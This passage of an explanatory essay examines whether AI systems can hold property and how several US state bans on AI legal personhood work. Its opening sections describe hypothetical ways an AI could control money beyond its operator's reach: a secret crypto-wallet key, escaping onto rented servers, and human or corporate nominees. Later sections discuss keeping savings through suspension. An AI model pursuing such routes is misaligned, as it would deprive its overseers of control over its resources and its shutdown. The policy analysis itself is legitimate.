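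### Control without legal title

An AI can control money without owning it. Kaste's report describes a hypothetical AI with access to a bank account and instructions to invest. The account would be in the name of a person or company, so the owner could close it and a court could freeze it without the AI's agreement.

A cryptocurrency wallet gives an AI more control. Anyone who has the wallet's secret key can move the coins, and the network doesn't check whether the key's user is a person. If an AI kept its key secret, nobody could transfer the money without its cooperation, even though no court would recognize the AI as the owner.

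How exposed that money is depends on who wants it:

- The AI's operator can copy the key if it is stored on the operator's machines, and can switch the AI off. The coins might then be stuck in the wallet for good, so switching it off would destroy the money without enriching anyone.
- A thief who got hold of the key would be robbing the operator in the eyes of the law, if there was an operator to complain. If an AI had escaped onto rented servers and nobody admitted to running it, there might be no one to report the theft.
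- A government would find the coins hard to seize without the key but fairly easy to make useless. Exchanges can refuse to convert them, and the companies that issue dollar-backed tokens can freeze the tokens in a particular wallet.

A wallet protects an AI's savings best while the AI does not spend them, because buying computing time from an ordinary company would probably require help from firms that obey court orders.

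David Gunkel, who writes about the ethics of technology, told Kaste that some European scholars propose to revive Roman slave law for AI agents, an idea that makes him uncomfortable. Roman masters often let a slave manage a fund called a *peculium*. The master owned this fund and could take it back, but many slaves saved enough in it to buy their freedom. Masters had a reason to allow this, since a slave with something to save for worked harder. The slave's savings depended on custom and the master's interest, much as an AI's would under the Ohio bill.

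#### Putting the property in someone else's name

People who cannot hold title sometimes put property in someone else's name. Some Japanese immigrants in California bought farmland in the names of their American-born children, who were citizens. The state tried to take land that one father farmed and his son owned, but the Supreme Court stopped it in 1948 because California had discriminated against the son. An AI could try the same thing with a human nominee, but it could not sue a nominee who kept the money, and the nominee would probably face no family pressure to return it.

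A company might be a more reliable nominee. *Human Indignity* (2018) cites the law professor Shawn Bayern's argument that anyone can in effect give an algorithm legal personhood by putting it in control of a limited liability company. The company would own the assets and the algorithm would make the decisions. According to AI Frontiers, existing state laws leave open whether a non-person may run a corporation. In Ohio, House Bill 469 would close this route by voiding any appointment of an AI as an officer, director or manager.

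Even where the route stays open, the state that creates a company can end it. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) contrasts corporations, which states can dissolve at their discretion, with human beings, whose basic rights no state may revoke. This power makes the corporate-style rights that Salib and Goldstein propose weaker than they look. When a company is dissolved, its creditors are paid and its shareholders get the rest. But a company that an AI ran for its own purposes might have no shareholders, and a court would have to decide where the remaining money went.

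Alexander and Simon argue that a future AI with the capacities of a person might deserve the stronger status, though they do not think today's language models qualify. They think the law could still require an off-switch for such an AI, provided the switch suspended it and preserved a copy instead of destroying it. Their argument concerns an AI's continued existence, but it is also relevant to property, because a suspended AI with secure title could still have its savings when it was switched on again.

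### For and against the bans

The best argument for the bans is accountability. Kalantry agrees with Idaho and Utah that AI should not be a legal person, though she rejects their reasons. She argues that if AIs were legal persons like corporations, a victim might be able to sue only the AI, and its developer would decide how much money it had. If a developer gave its AI $1 million and the AI caused $20 million of damage, the victims would lose $19 million unless a court made the developer pay. Courts seldom hold a corporation's owners liable for its debts.

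But a state can protect victims without banning AI ownership. Kalantry herself describes a California law that stops defendants from arguing that an AI acted on its own. A developer could not use that defence even if its AI had a bank account.

Another argument for the bans is that an AI with property rights could grow rich and powerful at people's expense. AI Frontiers takes this risk seriously and adds that AIs are easy to copy, so one company could create many legal persons. It also notes that a sufficiently powerful AI might accumulate wealth without legal status. A ban would therefore restrict law-abiding AIs the most, which are the AIs Salib and Goldstein hope to reward.

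Opponents of the bans mainly argue that they come too early and last too long. An AI with goals and assets of its own might obey the law to avoid a fine or keep its access to computing power, though AI Frontiers admits that nobody yet knows whether such incentives would work. None of the laws expires automatically. The Regulatory Review suggests that they should lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them, or be reconsidered if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has changed.

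The bans could also affect how much an AI trusts people. Salib and Goldstein want to grant rights early as a sign of good faith. But an AI that knew about the votes in Oklahoma and Tennessee would have some reason to doubt that a later grant would last, since a legislature could repeal the rights just as it could repeal the ban.

Critics of the bans do not necessarily want AIs to have money. Instead of a blanket ban, AI Frontiers suggests forbidding only particular things, such as AI voting or access to bank accounts and the stock market. That would let judges recognize AIs for other purposes, including liability. But for an AI that wanted to save, losing access to banks and shares could be nearly as damaging as a blanket ban.
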